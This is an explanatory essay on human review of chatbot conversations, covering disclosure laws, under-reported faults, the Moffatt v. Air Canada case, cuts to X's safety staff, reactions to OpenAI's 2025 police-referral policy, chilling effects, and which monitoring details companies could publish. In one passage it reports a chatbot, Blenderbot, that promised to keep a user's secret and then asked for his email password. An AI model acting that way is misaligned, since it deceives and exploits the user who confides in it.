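The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law. California requires companies to state what kinds of data they collect, why, and how long they keep them. Federal law forbids deceptive claims, which could include a false promise of confidentiality. Another California law, SB 243, has applied to "companion" chatbots since January 2026. It requires operators to publish their procedure for dealing with users who express suicidal thoughts, but it exempts customer-service bots like the pharmacy's.

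None of these laws requires a company to explain that complaints help it find faults, or to tell users how many people still check the model.

### Confiding in an unseen reader

In DuckDuckGo's survey, 32% of AI users had told a chatbot something they had kept from someone such as a close friend, parent or doctor. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) reports interviews in which people said they shared more when a chatbot seemed to understand them. One interviewee had talked to it a lot about grieving for a father. Most interviewees had taken no steps to protect their privacy in such conversations.

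A chatbot's sympathetic tone can also lead users to assume protections that do not exist. Gumusel and colleagues cite research in which Americans who used chatbots for mental health confused human-like empathy with accountability. A therapist has a professional duty of confidentiality, but a chatbot's provider is bound mainly by its own terms and general privacy law.

For most users, the worst result is that a stranger reads something embarrassing, but for a few it is much more serious. The Florida woman whose threats Anthropic reported to the police told investigators that she used Claude as a diary, according to *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*. A clear notice might not have stopped her from writing the messages, but she would have known that other people could read them.

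Monitoring works better when users speak openly, because software can't flag a plan that they never mention. Companies therefore have a reason to keep their monitoring notices discreet. But users who don't know they are being monitored can't weigh the protection against the loss of privacy.

### Faults that nobody reports

In *The Design of Everyday Things* (1988), Donald Norman describes an office computer on which pressing "return" instead of "enter" could destroy several minutes of work. The designer saw no problem because nobody had complained. When Norman asked the users, they said they often made this mistake. They reported other problems but not this one, because they blamed themselves for it.

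People may react the same way to chatbots because they often hear that good answers depend on good prompts. A customer who gets a confusing answer from the pharmacy's assistant may rephrase the question, get a better answer and never mention the first one.

Small losses at each step can leave the company with very few complaints. Suppose 30% of the customers who get a faulty answer notice the fault, 20% of those think it worth reporting, and 10% of those actually report it:

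0.3 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.6%

On average, the assistant will have given about 170 faulty answers by the time the first complaint arrives, and about 830 by the fifth. If a notice doubled the share of customers who thought reporting was worthwhile, both numbers would halve.

Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of side effects went unreported. Doctors usually know that they can report side effects, but most chatbot users may not know that a reporting system exists.

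Users can also lose some privacy when they complain. If someone with Keep Activity turned off sends feedback about Gemini, Google collects up to 24 hours of that person's recent chats. Trained staff review this material, and Google can keep it for up to three years. Christakis found that at least two other providers treat a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to train on the whole conversation, even if the user has opted out of training.

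Well-informed users may therefore decide not to report a fault. Companies could remove this obstacle by letting users submit a single answer, showing them exactly what they are about to send, and using it only to investigate the fault unless they agree to other uses.

### Relying on an answer that nobody checked

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the date on their ticket. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied afterwards, but the airline refused. Its policy, on a page linked from the chatbot's answer, did not allow refunds after travel.

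Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of its website against another. It ordered Air Canada to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

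The case also shows that a company can learn of a chatbot's error from a customer's complaint. After Moffatt sent a screenshot, an airline representative acknowledged the "misleading words" and said the company had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. By then Moffatt had paid for the flights.

*Moffatt* is a small-claims decision and does not bind other courts. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and the chatbot probably did not use a large language model. But modern models make the same mistake harder to spot because they write fluently. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length did not improve accuracy.

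Some companies expect the user to be the last check on the model. In its privacy notice, Google tells people to "supervise Gemini's web browsing and tasks closely" and not to rely on it for medical advice. A person who hasn't read the notice may assume someone at Google is watching each task.

A warning inside the answer is more likely to work. In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people medical questions, some with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed doubt in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. The pharmacy should put such warnings on the answers most likely to be wrong, since customers may learn to ignore a warning that appears on every answer.

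### When a company cuts its monitoring

Users can't tell when a company dismisses its reviewers. The model gives the same answers the next day, and the effect appears only when a new fault lasts longer than it would have before.

Suppose a service with ten million conversations a day reduces its random reviews from 1,000 a day to 250. If one conversation in 10,000 contains a certain fault, reviewers will take an average of 40 days to find a case, up from ten. In that time the service will produce about 40,000 faulty conversations instead of 10,000. Its users could not know that a larger team might have found the fault a month earlier.

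For example, after Elon Musk bought the social media company Twitter (now X) in October 2022, the press reported mass layoffs. The effect on safety work became much clearer when Australia's eSafety Commissioner used its legal powers to demand figures. In January 2024 the regulator reported that the company had cut its trust and safety staff by 30% and its safety engineers by 80%, and had become slower to respond to users' reports of hateful content.

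California's SB 53 gives the public a limited view of such changes at AI companies. Large frontier developers must publish their safety frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days. But the frameworks cover catastrophic risks, so a company could halve the team that reads ordinary conversations without changing its framework. Outsiders may not even know whom to ask. *Do Chatbot Developers Act Responsibly toward their Users?* found that OpenAI, Google, xAI and DeepSeek did not name anyone on their websites as accountable for responsible AI.

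Companies could publish how many conversations human reviewers check each month and how long it typically takes to decide on a flagged one. If the first number suddenly fell or the second suddenly rose, outsiders would know that something had changed. They would still have to find out why, since better software can also reduce the need for reviewers.

### The reaction in August 2025

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), a long post about users in distress, briefly mentioned that human reviewers assess users' threats against others and may refer them to the police.

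OpenAI had already disclosed that it used people's prompts to prevent misuse and relied partly on human reviewers, as Gizmodo's *OpenAI Gives Us a Glimpse of How It Monitors for Misuse* points out, but many people reacted as if the practice were new. Al-Sibai collected comments from critics who feared that armed police would make a mental health crisis worse, or that political pressure would extend reporting to other subjects. A public defender worried about criminal defence lawyers, who often write about crimes. Al-Sibai also asked how OpenAI would stop someone from impersonating another person and making threats to get police sent to that person's home.

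Al-Sibai thought the policy also seemed to contradict Sam Altman's recent call for chatbot users to have the kind of privacy they have with a therapist, lawyer or doctor. Ari Cohn, a lawyer at a free-speech group, was less sympathetic to the critics and called the policy a predictable response to lawsuits over harm to unwell people.

These comments show what some critics feared, but a journalist chose them, so they can't show how most users felt. The announcement also worried businesses. The Stack's *OpenAI, Anthropic admissions trigger privacy compliance concerns* quotes a source who saw a "huge amount" of accidental personal account use even at organisations with business licences. Staff there may have put confidential material into chats that reviewers could open.

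OpenAI could have prevented some of the anger by explaining its monitoring practice in the product before people confided in it. Instead, many users learned about the monitoring from headlines, after they had written things they might have kept to themselves.

### Whether people hold back once they know

The best-known evidence on self-censorship comes from 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed the scale of the agency's internet surveillance. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney compared traffic to 48 terrorism-related Wikipedia articles before and after the first reports that June. Views fell by roughly 20%, and the longer-term trend turned downwards.

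Marthews and Tucker's *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* used Google data on 282 search terms in 11 countries. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, people also searched less for terms that raters considered personally sensitive. This second finding matters more for a chatbot that discusses health and relationships.

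Both studies compare periods, so other events could explain part of the change, and neither could show why individual users had stopped. Sören Preibusch's *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), by contrast, found that public interest in privacy rose briefly but people's habits hardly changed in the long run.

There is less evidence about chatbots. *User Privacy Harms and Risks in Conversational AI* (2024) describes a man who asked the chatbot Blenderbot to help him request a pay rise. It promised to keep his secret, then asked for an email address and password. He felt watched and worried that it might contact his boss. The paper suggests that this unease can make people hold back, but an interview can't measure how often they do.

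*It's Only a Computer* (2014), an older experiment by Lucas, Gratch and colleagues, comes closer to testing the effect of a human presence. Participants talked about themselves to an interviewer on a screen. Some believed a person was operating it, and others believed it was fully automatic. Those who believed it was automatic reported less fear of disclosing things and showed their sadness more openly. A reviewer who might read the chat later is less intrusive than a live operator, so a notice about human review would probably have a smaller effect.

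Direct tests of such notices are hard to find, but a provider could run one fairly easily by showing a clearer notice to a random half of its new users and comparing how often the two groups raise sensitive subjects. It should also survey both groups later, because people who stop confiding in a chatbot might turn to a friend or a doctor instead, and the change is clearly a loss for safety only if they tell nobody.

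### What to disclose and what to keep back

Some details of monitoring help abusers. If a provider published the phrases and scores that trigger a review, someone planning an attack could reword a message until it passed. But random sampling works even if everyone knows about it. If reviewers read one in every 1,000 conversations at random, they have a 63% chance of reading at least one conversation from a person who holds 1,000 abusive ones.

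Companies can therefore describe how monitoring works and what may follow from it, while keeping the triggers secret.

| Safe to tell users | Reasonable to keep back |
|---|---|
| That people may read chats, and for what purposes | The phrases, scores and patterns that cause a flag |
| The share of chats that reviewers read at random | The rules that select suspicious chats |
| The number of flags, bans and police referrals | Details of current investigations |
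| What can happen after a review, and how to appeal | The names of individual reviewers |

People in distress mostly need to know what may happen to them. Someone who reads only that a company "may contact the authorities" could easily fear that mentioning suicide will bring the police to their door. OpenAI said that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, which may have reassured some users. But such a promise has to stay accurate, and the company soon made an exception for minors.

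OpenAI already explains some of its interventions without revealing the triggers. Users can name a trusted contact, and *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* explains that trained people review the situation before the contact receives an alert. The alert mentions a concern about self-harm but includes no text from the chat. OpenAI's *Keeping Users Safe in the Age of AI* (2025) gives parents a similar explanation of alerts about teenagers.

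Christakis suggests telling users when the company escalates their conversation for human review. This would let people correct misunderstandings, but it could warn a dangerous person that an investigation had begun. Abusers could also send test messages to learn which ones triggered a notice. A company could reduce both risks by sending notices in monthly batches after cases close and withholding them when the police ask. Even then, a detector that wrongly flagged a million people would lead to a million unsettling messages.

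Christakis also proposes a "Sealed Mode" for subjects such as health. It would exclude these chats from training and advertising, delete them quickly, allow human access only in exceptional cases and record each time this happens. This would protect users more strongly than a promise in a privacy policy. But it would prevent reviewers from sampling medical conversations at random, so they could miss bad advice about medicines that no detector was designed to catch. A provider could ask users of this mode to let reviewers read a small random sample of their chats, although users who agree may differ from those who refuse.

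Telling people about monitoring can also make them trust the answers too much. *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), by Pennycook, Bear and colleagues, reports an experiment in which putting warnings on some false headlines made people rate the false headlines without warnings as more accurate, apparently because they assumed that someone had checked those. Customers who learn that the pharmacy reviews chats might likewise assume that a pharmacist has approved the answer on their screen.

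The pharmacy could avoid this with a short notice above the chat: "A computer program writes these answers, and nobody checks them before you see them. Our staff read some chats to find mistakes. Please report anything that looks wrong, because we rely on these reports. Ask a pharmacist before you combine medicines." It could then ask a few hundred customers whether they think a person checked their answer, and change the wording if many still say yes.
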